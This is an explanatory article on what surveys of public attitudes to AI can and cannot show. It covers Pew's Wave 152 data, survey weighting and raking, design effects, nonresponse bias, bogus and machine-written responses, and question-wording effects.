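# What surveys of attitudes to AI can and cannot show: single-wave data, survey weights and dependency patterns

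## What a survey of AI attitudes records

A survey of attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) puts a fixed set of questions to a sample of people to learn what a larger population, usually the adults of one country, knows about the technology, feels about it and expects from it. Polling firms, universities, companies and governments run them. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drew on a database of about 1,800 such questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. They see three broad uses for the results: understanding how beliefs and emotions connect to behaviour, monitoring how AI affects people's lives, and giving the people it affects some voice in its development. They also report a lack of high-quality tracking studies, which follow opinion over time, and warn that results depend heavily on how researchers frame a question, whom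 they sample and when they ask.

Many surveys of attitudes to AI record only the answers that a few thousand people gave in a single week. A legislator may want to know whether opinion is hardening, and a campaigner what would shift it, but those answers alone can't show either.

### Wave 152

Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, surveyed US adults about AI from 12 to 18 August 2024. The respondents belong to its American Trends Panel, a pool of randomly recruited adults who answer Pew's questionnaires repeatedly. Each round is called a wave, and this was Wave 152. According to Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 5,410 people answered, 5,195 of them online and 215 by telephone. They represent everyone aged 18 or over living in the United States outside institutions such as prisons.

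Four of the questions appear below in shortened wording, with the percentages of US adults from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025). The labels in capitals are the questions' names in the data file.

| Name | Question | Answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CNCEXC | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | More excited than concerned 11; more concerned than excited 51; equally concerned and excited 38 |
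| TRSTAIPRS | Will AI ever reach a point where you would trust it with important decisions for you? | Yes 13; no 63; not sure 23 |
| AIREG | Which worries you more about the US government and AI? | That it will go too far in regulating 21; that it will not go far enough 58; not sure 21 |
| REGCONFG | How much confidence do you have in the US government to regulate AI effectively? | A great deal 2; quite a bit 5; some 22; not too much 41; none 21; not sure 9 |

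### Inside the data file

Pew Research Center releases its survey data to the public, so anyone can open the file behind these percentages. It has one row for each respondent and one column for each question, with further columns for background traits and a weight. Four invented rows show the layout:

| Person | CNCEXC | TRSTAIPRS | AIREG | REGCONFG | Age | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 65+ | 0.5 |
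| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 30–49 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 18–29 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 50–64 | 0.8 |

The numbers in the question columns are codes, which Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152 August 2024 Final Questionnaire* (2025) defines. For REGCONFG, codes 1 (a great deal of confidence) to 5 (none) are ordered categories. A 4 means less confidence than a 3, but nobody has measured whether the steps between codes are equal. Code 6 means "not sure" and is not part of this order, and 99 means the respondent left the question blank.

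CNCEXC is easier to misread. Code 1 is more excited, 2 is more concerned and 3 is equally concerned and excited, so the middle position has the highest number. Pew asked nearly the same question in November 2021, when the shares were 18%, 37% and 45%. By 2024, the "more concerned" share had risen to 51%, and the shares for codes 1 and 3 had each fallen by 7 points. Those two falls cancel out in the average of the codes, which is 2.27 in both years, so an analyst who uses the average may conclude that attitudes did not change.

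Background traits such as age, education and party mostly come from separate profile surveys, as Pew Research Center's *Codebook and Instructions for Working with American Trends Panel Data* (2018) explains. The party listed for a respondent is therefore the one they named in an earlier survey.

The last column is the survey weight, which determines how much each respondent counts. Pew sets the weights so that the sample matches the population on chosen traits. The weighted share of the four invented people who are more concerned than excited is the sum of the weights for code 2 divided by the sum of all the weights, which is (0.5 + 1.9) / 4.0, or 60%. Counting each person equally gives 50%. Pew's published percentages for US adults are all weighted.

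### Asking once, asking again, asking the same people

In a cross-sectional survey, everyone responds once, at about the same time. Wave 152 on its own is one example. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses another to examine whether trust in AI and the perception of risk predict support for regulating it. In that survey, 1,099 US adults responded between May and July 2023.

In a repeated cross-section, researchers put the same questions to a new sample at each date, so they can compare group averages over time but not track individuals. The published results of Pew Research Center's concern question can be read in the same way. The "more concerned" share was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in the summer of 2023, 51% in August 2024 and 52% in June 2026. These figures show that the share jumped between the end of 2022 and the middle of 2023 and has been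 flat at each reading since, but not how many people moved into the "more concerned" group or whether some later left it.

To track how individuals' answers change, an analyst needs panel data, which link the same people's answers from two or more dates. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides such data. The centre, at the University of Pennsylvania, questioned 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026 and reached 1,241 of them again in June and July. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5%, a difference well within sampling error. But the correlation between people's earlier and later answers to that question was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that the first answers predicted the second exactly. Many people therefore answered differently the second time even though the overall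 share barely changed, but a different answer does not necessarily mean a changed opinion. Some panels run for longer. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey* went to US participants who had already answered five earlier rounds about their use and perceptions of AI.

The American Trends Panel is a panel in the sense of a pool of people, so an analysis of Wave 152 alone is still cross-sectional, however many years its respondents have belonged to the pool. Pew's files include an identifier, QKEY, that lets analysts link one person's answers across waves, but Pew generally supplies weights only for single waves and urges caution with other analyses.

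### Four kinds of claim

People use these data to make claims of four kinds, and the kinds differ in what they need.

A claim about a level concerns how many people think something, such as "In August 2024, 51% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life." Its estimand, the exact quantity a study is designed to estimate, is the share of all US adults who would have picked that answer in the week of the survey. A survey from a single date can support the claim, but only if its respondents, after weighting, resemble the population in the characteristics related to their answers and understood the question as its writers meant it.

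A claim about a pattern concerns who thinks something, or which views go together. Pew Research Center reported from Wave 152 that men are more excited about AI than women. In the Annenberg survey of summer 2026, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, against 29% of heavy users. Data from one date are enough for this kind of claim too, but the analyst needs both pieces of information about the same person. In Wave 152, 58% of adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 62% had not too much confidence or none in its ability to regulate AI effectively. Those totals are consistent with an overlap of anywhere from 20% to 58% of adults, so finding the actual figure requires each person's answers from the data file.

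Pew asked one random half of the Wave 152 sample what AI would do to elections, and the other half what it would do to the news people get. Nobody answered both questions, so the file contains no direct evidence on whether the two worries go together. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) uses patterns from 4,538 Wave 152 respondents to consider where public distrust might hold back AI in transport. It presents the connection as descriptive only, because Pew had asked about AI in general.

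Claims about change need answers to the same question from comparable samples on at least two dates. Gallup's statement that Americans "have cooled" toward AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes describes totals, so a repeated cross-section can support it. A further claim that a third of former enthusiasts have changed their minds would require panel data.

Claims about causes require the most evidence. Research!America, an advocacy group for health research, polled US adults in August 2023 and in each January from 2024 to 2026. It reported that a growing share see AI as a risk to them and a shrinking share see it as a benefit. Four polls are the right kind of evidence for that claim about change. The group then attributed the shift to people "becoming more informed". To support that explanation, it would need to compare people's answers with those the same people would have given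 had they learned less. An experiment provides such a comparison by giving information to a random half of the participants. Other designs approximate it with assumptions that the researcher has to defend. The totals from four polls do not provide it, and people might have soured on AI over those years for many other reasons.

### What a single date leaves open

A well-weighted cross-section can estimate the joint distribution of the answers, which is the share of the population that gives each possible combination. The four questions from Wave 152 have three, three, three and six options, so there are 162 possible combinations. Every level and pattern among those questions at that date can be calculated from the 162 shares. The shares cannot establish how people arrived at their answers, because many different processes can produce the same shares.

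Two answers are associated if knowing one helps to predict the other. They are conditionally associated if that remains true among people who gave the same answer to a third question. To illustrate the difference, suppose that 400 people answer three of Pew's questions, each reduced to two options: whether AI is more likely to harm or to benefit them personally, whether they are more concerned than excited, and whether they worry that regulation will not go far enough. The counts are invented.

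| Expects for self | Feeling about AI | Worries about too little regulation | Does not | Share who worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More concerned | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| Harm | Not more concerned | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| Benefit | More concerned | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| Benefit | Not more concerned | 32 | 128 | 20% |
| Everyone | More concerned | 136 | 64 | 68% |
| Everyone | Not more concerned | 64 | 136 | 32% |

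In the bottom two rows, 68% of concerned people worry about too little regulation, compared with 32% of the rest. Among people who expect AI to harm them personally, however, the share is 80% whether or not they are concerned, and among those who expect to benefit, it is 20% either way. Concern and worry about regulation are therefore associated overall, but once the analyst knows what a person expects for himself or herself, knowing whether that person is concerned does not help predict whether he or she worries about too little regulation.

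The expectation of harm may produce both the concern and the wish for regulation. Or general concern about AI may lead people to expect harm, which then leads them to want regulation. Or people who favour regulation may come to expect harm from whatever lacks it, and grow concerned as a result. With suitable numbers, each of these three explanations reproduces all eight counts exactly. They differ in what would happen if a reassuring campaign lowered people's general concern and did nothing else. Under the second explanation, fewer people would then want regulation, while under the other two the demand for it would not change. A sample a thousand times larger would measure the same eight shares more precisely but would not help to choose among the explanations.

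Cross-tabulations soon become unreadable with more than three questions. Even eight questions make 28 pairs, many of them associated to some degree. Researchers therefore draw a dependency graph, a diagram whose points are survey items and whose lines, or edges, mark conditional dependence. Two items are conditionally dependent if their answers still predict each other once the analyst holds the other measured answers fixed. The graph keeps only these conditional links, to try to show more clearly how people's views are related.

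Rafe and Das (2026), in *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery*, drew such graphs from eight Wave 152 questions, including all those in the examples above. They sorted 4,788 respondents into five groups and estimated for each group a directed acyclic graph (DAG), whose edges are arrows that never form a loop. They tell readers not to interpret an arrow, such as one between "trust in AI" and "regulation", as a cause or a sequence in time. Because Wave 152 is cross-sectional, they write, the graphs are "dependency summaries rather than causal or longitudinal graphs". They also do not present the edges as design-based population parameters, which are quantities like Pew's 51% that can be generalized to all US adults because of how Pew drew and weighted its sample. They estimated the graphs from unweighted answers and used the weights only to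 check how much the results would change.

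## Checking who answered and how the weights were built

Pew's 51% "more concerned" figure applies to all US adults only if Pew's sampling and weighting worked. Pew publishes enough detail about both for a reader to check them.

### From a letter to a weight

Pew Research Center recruits its panel by post, according to its *Methodology* for Wave 152. It draws a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's address list, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and mails each one a letter and an advance incentive. It invites the adult with the next birthday to join. Before 2018, it recruited members through random calls to landlines and mobile phones.

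Each panel member starts with a base weight that reflects their probability of recruitment. For example, the birthday rule gives someone who lives alone a better chance of being recruited than someone who shares an address with two other adults, so the person living alone should count for less. Pew then calibrates the base weights, adjusting them until the panel matches known population totals. This compensates for people who declined to join or have since dropped out.

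For Wave 152, Pew invited 5,961 panel members. It included every Hispanic man, non-Hispanic Black man and non-Hispanic Asian adult on the panel to report on these groups more precisely, and sampled the rest at lower rates. A further adjustment corrects for that imbalance. In principle, a member who had a one-in-two chance of being invited counts twice as much as one who was certain to be invited. The 551 Asian adults who answered make up 10% of respondents, but in the weighted results they count only for their share of the population.

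After the fieldwork, Pew calibrated the weights again, this time among the 5,410 people who had completed the survey. Most of the benchmarks, including age, gender, education, race and region, come from large government surveys. Those for party, religion and frequency of internet use come from Pew's own National Public Opinion Reference Survey. Pew then trimmed the weights at about the 1st and 99th percentiles, pulling the most extreme values in to those limits. Trimming stops a handful of people from dominating the results, but it makes the weighted sample match the benchmarks a little less closely.

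Pew Research Center explains in *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote* that since June 2025 it has also weighted its samples to match the result of the 2024 election. Pew describes the overall effect as small, with some results becoming slightly more Republican.

### Raking two traits at once

With so many benchmarks, nobody has a reliable population count for every combination of traits, and many combinations would contain no respondents at all. Raking, a common form of calibration, gets round this by matching one set of totals at a time. Pew uses it for the reference survey, as Pew Research Center's *2025 NPORS Methodology Statement* (2025) shows. Suppose that 100 people answer a survey in a country where half of adults are under 50 and 40% have a degree:

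| | Degree | No degree | Total | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 50 or over | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 | |
| Target | 40 | 60 | | 100 |

The analyst first multiplies everyone under 50 by 50/40 and everyone else by 50/60. The age totals are now right, but the graduates add up to 62.5 instead of 40. Multiplying graduates by 40/62.5 and the others by 60/37.5 corrects education and upsets age again, though by less than before: the under-50s now add up to 44. One more round brings them to 49.6, and after a few more both sets of totals hold. The final weights are:

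| | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 0.88 | 2.36 |
| 50 or over | 0.45 | 1.21 |

The ten people under 50 without a degree now represent nearly 24% of the population. If they are unusual, the weights magnify the error. Raking also doesn't change the link between age and education in the sample. The odds of having a degree are three times as high among people under 50 as among older people, before and after raking, even if the true ratio is two. To prevent this, Pew includes benchmarks for some pairs of traits, such as education by age, in its weighting.

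### What unequal weights cost

When some people count for much more than others, an estimate depends on fewer people and varies more from sample to sample. The design effect measures this loss. It is the number of times by which the variance of an estimate exceeds what a simple random sample of the same size would give. The statistician Leslie Kish supplied a widely used approximation:

design effect = 1 + (standard deviation of the weights / mean of the weights)²

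The fraction in brackets is the coefficient of variation. In the raking example, the weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.54, so the design effect is 1 + 0.54², or 1.29. Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives the effective sample size, about 77 here. Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it gives the same design effect for every question. If the traits used for weighting predict an answer well, weighting reduces precision less than the formula implies and may even increase it.

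Readers can often work out a design effect from the published sample size and margin of error. For a simple random sample of 5,410 people, the 95% margin of error on a share near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 5,410), or 1.33 percentage points. Pew gives 1.6 points for Wave 152. The margin grows with the square root of the variance, so the design effect is about (1.6 / 1.33)², or 1.44, and the effective sample size is about 3,750. Because Pew rounds the margin, the effective sample size could be roughly 3,500 to 4,000.

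The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports the design effect of its AI survey directly. In the first of the two 2026 rounds it was 1.68, so the 1,330 respondents count as about 790 effective respondents, and the margin of error is 3.5 points. Pew has four times as many respondents as Annenberg and nearly five times as many effective respondents.

A low design effect does not show that a sample is representative. Alongside Wave 152, Pew surveyed 1,013 AI experts found through the programmes of 21 conferences. It emailed 7,933 people, so about one in eight answered. No official source counts AI experts by age or employer, so Pew had no benchmarks for weighting and left the answers unweighted. The survey's margin of error is 3.1 points, the same as for a simple random sample of that size, which implies a design effect of 1. Pew nonetheless cautions that the results represent only the experts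 who responded.

### The 91% and the 3%

Of the panel members Pew invited to Wave 152, 91% completed it, but these people had already agreed to take surveys regularly. The cumulative response rate covers every stage from the first contact: 11% responded to the recruitment survey, 73% of those Pew then invited agreed to join the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active in August 2024, and 91% of the active members in the sample answered. Multiplying these rates gives 2.9%, which Pew rounds to 3%.

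Nearly all the loss therefore came before anyone saw a question about AI. The subject of Wave 152 could have put off at most the 9% who dropped out at the last stage. But a dislike of technology may have kept people off a mostly online panel years earlier. Pew's more recent AI surveys have similar response rates. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, report 87% within the panel and 3% overall for February 2026, and Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives 86% and 3% for June.

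A low response rate, even one of 3%, biases an unweighted share only if respondents and non-respondents differ. The bias equals the proportion of people who did not respond multiplied by the difference between the two groups. If 51% of respondents and 45% of non-respondents are more concerned than excited about AI, a survey with a 3% response rate overstates the share by 0.97 × 6, or 5.8 percentage points. With a 45% response rate, the same difference produces an error of 3.3 points.

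Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning in *Public opinion trends in American society* to defend surveys whose response rates have dropped. The rate for the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, fell from 75% in 1976 to 45% in 2024. They argue that such surveys remain valuable because probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, still tend to produce more accurate estimates than volunteer samples. Panels like Pew's only partly meet that definition. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the accuracy of estimates among demographic subgroups* acknowledges that the chance of selecting an address is known, but the chance that the person living there will join and keep answering is not.

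The best evidence for weighted panels comes from comparing survey results with facts established elsewhere. In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center put the same questions to 29,937 adults in three probability-based panels, including its own, and three opt-in samples, whose members sign themselves up online. Pew Research Center (2023) then checked 28 variables, on subjects such as voting, health and work, against high-quality government data. The average error of the opt-in samples was twice that of the panels. People who agree to join a panel are unusual, but weighting seems to make them fairly representative of the public on most everyday facts. However, none of the 28 variables was an opinion about AI, and there is no government count of people worried about AI to compare with survey results.

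### What weights cannot repair

Calibration gives everyone with the same traits roughly the same adjustment. Suppose that half of all graduates under 50 like AI, and that 3.3% of those who like it answer the survey, compared with 2.7% of the rest. Then 55% of the respondents in this group like AI. Doubling or halving the weight of the whole group leaves the figure at 55%. Weights remove only the differences between respondents and non-respondents that the weighting traits explain. Statisticians call selection informative when it is still related to the answers after such adjustments.

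Pew interviewed people in English and Spanish, and it warns that its Asian respondents are mainly English speakers who may not represent all Asian adults. Weighting can correct the share of Asian adults in the sample, but it can't add the views of people who speak only Korean or Vietnamese.

Even a very weak link between answering and opinion can do a lot of damage. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed how much in 2018, with an exact formula for the error of an unweighted average, which *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) restates:

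error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the population, between being in the sample and holding the view, f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the view in the population, which is 0.5 when half of people hold it.

If 5,410 people respond from a population of 260 million adults, the square root of the number of adults per respondent is about 219. With a correlation of 0.0005 between holding a view and taking part, the error for a view that half the country holds is 0.0005 × 219 × 0.5, or 5.5 percentage points, so the survey would report 55.5%. In a sample this small relative to the population, even this small correlation means that people with the view are about a quarter more likely to take part than people without it (23 in every million against 19). Random selection with full response would typically produce a correlation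 of about 0.00006, about an eighth as large.

Meng also asked what size of simple random sample would have the same expected error. This bias-aware effective sample size is at most f / (1 − f) divided by ρ², which comes to 83 people here. The figure of 3,750 from the design effect accounts only for the precision lost to unequal weights. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because for a given correlation the error and the margin of error shrink at the same rate. The unweighted estimate in this example stays about four margins of error from the truth however many people answer.

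The formula can be applied to election surveys because the vote count later reveals the correct answer. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied it to a 2024 study of 60,000 US adults whom the polling firm YouGov had matched to the population on traits such as gender and race. Before any weighting, the average correlation between responding and voting for Donald Trump was −0.0044 across the states. The 4,222 respondents in Texas gave an estimate of Trump's share only as accurate as a simple random sample of 19 people would, and the equivalent number was no higher than 22 in any state. These calculations included people who did not vote, which probably accounts for part of the shortfall, but the correlation was still −0.0030 among confirmed voters.

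Druckman and colleagues report that the American National Election Studies, a well-regarded probability survey, missed the 2024 presidential vote by about 5.7 points, and that opt-in samples generally did as well or better. Weights that included the election result removed most of the error, but ordinary weights may not. They suggest that Trump supporters are less willing to accept survey invitations than other people with the same demographic traits. Trust in institutions may explain some of this reluctance, and it could plausibly be related to opinions on AI regulation too.

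*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) describes a huge survey through Facebook that overstated first-dose vaccination among US adults and did worse than a small probability survey. The Facebook data could still help reveal relative changes, so a sample that gets a level wrong may be usable for some comparisons. Such a sample can also mislead about patterns, since selection can create an association between two answers. *Big data, big problems* (2021) notes that the formula does not directly apply when people misreport their own status, because the total error then includes wrong answers as well as the effect of who responded.

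### Who takes part in surveys about AI

No one can calculate Meng's correlation for concern about AI, because the true share of people who are concerned is unknown. But several comparisons suggest that the people who are easiest to survey are also unusually familiar with AI.

In November 2024, Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,370 US adults online. Its report, *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public*, put the share who had ever used ChatGPT at 40%, after an elaborate statistical adjustment for age, sex, race, income, education, region and party. Three months later, Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* put it six points lower, although the true figure should not have fallen. Pew interviews some people by phone and lends others a tablet and an internet connection, while Rethink Priorities could reach only people who were already online.

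That explains only part of the gap. Only 1.1% of the Rethink Priorities sample used the internet less than several times a week, compared with an estimated 6.1% of the population. Even if none of the missing 5% had tried ChatGPT, including them would have lowered the estimate only from 40% to 38%. Rethink Priorities also suggests that members of online panels are keener to try new technology than other internet users, which could explain the rest. Pew's benchmark for frequency of internet use would not fully correct for this eagerness either.

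German data suggest that recruiting people through social media advertisements skews survey results on opinions about AI less than results on its use. GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) compares 1,768 people who joined a panel through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram with 800 from a probability survey, all in 2023. The shares choosing each answer about ChatGPT use differed by an average of 37% relative to the probability sample, and the proportion of regular users was twice as high in the advertisement sample. For four statements about AI, the average difference was 15%. Relative differences look large when few people choose an answer, as with regular use in 2023, so the gap between opinions and use may be smaller than these percentages suggest.

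Attitudes to AI are also linked to whether people say they are willing to take part. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel that combines humans and AI. Those who said they probably would averaged 3.63 on a scale of favourable attitudes to AI, compared with 3.13 for those who said they probably would not. The willing group also had a higher share of men and leaned further to the right politically. An invitation that mentions AI probably selects more strongly on this attitude than an invitation to a general panel, so the result is mainly a warning for researchers who advertise "a survey about artificial intelligence".

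Following up the people who did not answer would be better still, but researchers rarely manage it. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey, carried out more than a decade ago, that asked experts when machines would match human abilities. The researchers wrote personally to 28 experts who had not answered. The replies gave no sign that non-respondents expected a later date, but the researchers considered the number too small to judge with confidence.

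For a general survey, an easier check is to compare a variable closely tied to the topic before and after weighting. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring 2026 survey, 546 of 1,330 respondents (41%) said they had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. Weighting by age, sex, race, education and region lowered the share to 38%. The unweighted sample thus contained too many heavy users, and weighting removed about three percentage points of the excess, but the weights can't show whether any remains.

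Larger gaps between surveys usually come from how the surveys were designed rather than from who answered. About 83% of Annenberg's respondents had used or interacted with AI in the past month, while Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, quote a Pew survey from the same season in which 49% had ever used a chatbot. No plausible difference in who answered would produce a gap of 34 points, but "interacting with AI" covers far more than using a chatbot. Similarly, 35% to 40% of US workers say they use AI on the job, while the main survey of US firms put adoption at 5% to 7%. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, attribute much of this difference to survey design.

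### Careless and machine-written answers

Weighting is valid only if each row in the file describes a real person who tried to answer. In opt-in surveys, which pay anyone who signs up, this is often not the case. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put four trap questions to 11,114 opt-in respondents in November 2024. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social media platform that does not exist. In all, 18% failed at least one of the questions.

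Such respondents tend to say yes. Before any screening, 7% of Mercer's sample answered yes to at least ten of fifteen yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon traits. Removing those who failed a trap question cut the share to 1%. Keeping only people whose names appear in a database of registered voters, another popular remedy, raised it to 12%, mostly because honest respondents were more likely to withhold their names.

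Careless yes answers distort estimates more when the true answer is rarely yes. Suppose that 7% of a sample says yes to everything and the rest answer truthfully. A view that half the public holds comes out at 53.5%, an error many readers would accept. A habit that 5% of people have, such as asking a chatbot for legal advice, comes out at nearly 12%. Correlations can be distorted even more. If two such habits are actually unrelated, the 7% who claim both create a correlation of 0.57 between them. An analyst drawing a dependency graph from these data would find a strong edge produced entirely by careless answers.

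AI models are another source of false answers. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who get help from a chatbot, programs that complete a survey once someone gives them the link, and programs that operate on a survey platform and take surveys unaided. They argue that alarming reports have failed to distinguish these and lacked proper benchmarks. One of these researchers works for the survey platform Prolific and another has advised it. Help from chatbots is common where people must write something. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* reports that 34% of participants in a survey on one popular platform admitted to using a model for open-ended questions. In the pilot study in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with such a question, though people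 also copy and paste for innocent reasons.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave the same tests to 211 people in person to establish how often real people fail them. They kept five tests that real people almost always passed, including checks on typing rhythm and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a version of Amazon's Mechanical Turk. One program, whose designer knew all the tests, went undetected, but running it cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1.

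Pew's panel also gives cheats little financial reason to use such programs. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, the center's head of methods, estimates that a cheat with five automated accounts could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys. A member of Pew's panel has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, so the same cheat would earn $22 a month. Nothing prevents a member from consulting a chatbot, but almost all the questions in Wave 152 have fixed answer choices, and clicking one takes less effort than asking a chatbot.

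Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who passed gave 1.04. Zhang and colleagues conclude that machine answers inflated the apparent acceptance of AI. But some of the failures may have come from real people who pasted in a chatbot's text and see nothing wrong with it. If so, researchers who use opt-in samples to study attitudes to AI would overstate approval by keeping the flagged answers, but would lose some real people who approve of AI by deleting them.

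## Checking what the questions measured

A sample can match the population on every benchmark and still mislead if respondents answered a different question from the one the analyst has in mind. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports that in a 2025 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, 42% of Americans said that AI's benefits outweigh its costs and 41% said the reverse. In Pew's survey that year, 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned. Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI, while Pew asked how the spread of AI in daily life makes people feel. Someone who likes a chatbot but worries about where the technology is heading can answer the first question favourably and the second unfavourably.

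### Wording, order and answer options

The answers a survey offers also affect its results. Pew's respondents had to pick one of three feelings, so someone who was both cautious and curious had no obvious answer. YouGov (2026) let 1,099 US adult citizens tick every word that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". Adding detail to a question can also change the result. In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), people were sceptical about AI in warfare in general, but a plurality supported its use in a specific case.

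Comparing polls can't isolate the effect of wording, because the polls usually differ in date and sample as well. A survey experiment avoids this by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), US participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of the texts described the systems in human terms, such as "how they think", and half avoided such language. The 366 people who read the humanlike versions and the 352 who read the plain ones ended up with similar views on matters such as whether humans might lose control of AI. With groups of that size, the study would usually have detected a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which most researchers would call small. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and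 their views shifted substantially.

The content of a text about AI thus seems to matter more than its style. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an online experiment with 2,142 participants in which a favourable account of AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulating it. Any information that comes before a question therefore deserves close attention, particularly in polls that test campaign messages. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises one such survey for seeking AI rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats".

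A short preamble may do little to change people's answers. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a pause after reading that "some experts" had proposed one, with no mention of experts who opposed it. But when YouGov tested a similar question in April 2023, support for a six-month pause was 58% with no preamble, 61% when the question mentioned supporters, and 60% when it mentioned supporters and opponents.

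The name of the technology made little difference in 2018, when 2,000 Americans said how far they agreed that "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" should be carefully managed. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* puts the average scores for "AI and robots" and "robots" within 0.03 and 0.09 points of the score for "AI", with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.05. Chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in seven. Names may matter more when people judge a particular system. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in two studies preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot". In research that Tech Monitor describes, people rated a "statistical model" as more trustworthy than systems with other labels, although the system's task mattered more than its label.

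Question order can also affect the answers, because thoughts prompted by one question carry over to the next. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025), a random half of respondents rated AI's benefits before its risks, and the others did the reverse. Randomizing the order averages any order effect but doesn't remove it. If 54% rate the risks as high when asked about them first and 60% when asked second, the published figure will be 57%. Pew records the order in the data file, so an analyst can compare the two halves. With 5,000 respondents and a design effect like Wave 152's, that comparison has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed.

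### What people picture

Until 2025, Pew introduced its AI questions by saying that AI learns tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, told respondents that some AI "can replace humans for many tasks" and mentioned military programmes and law enforcement. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in several countries, gave self-driving cars, medical data and manufacturing as examples. People who have just read about military programmes and AI replacing humans may well have a different technology in mind from people who have read about speech recognition.

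Everyone in each of these surveys got the same description, so the results can't show how much the description affected people's answers. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* describes a better design, in which each respondent saw five applications drawn at random from a list of 14. An analyst can then check, for example, whether support is higher among people who saw disease diagnosis.

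A more precise definition isn't always clearer. Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast on AI, that she avoids jargon by thinking of a retired aunt who might ask, "What do you mean by patterns?" In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults what type of AI came to mind first, without defining AI for them. Chatbots were named by 29%, and robots or science fiction by 8%.

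In October 2025, Second Raven asked 500 US adults the Ipsos question, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about when they answered. Among those who mentioned only effects on individuals, 62% agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Among the 36% who mentioned effects on society, 31% agreed. Second Raven concludes that the frame people used, individual or social, determined their answer. But respondents were not randomly assigned a frame, and the interview came after they had answered. People who already disliked AI may have cited job losses and surveillance to explain their answer.

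### Agreeing with opposite statements

Eom and colleagues asked 2,519 US adults in October 2025 about the effects of using AI in science and technology. They found that 69.5% agreed that it will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable ones. The two shares add up to 121.2%, so at least 21.2% of respondents must have agreed with both.

One possible explanation is agreement bias, a tendency to agree with statements whatever their content, out of politeness, haste or lack of an opinion. The other is ambivalence. The statements don't contradict each other, and someone who expects both new medicines and new weapons from AI has good reason to agree with both.

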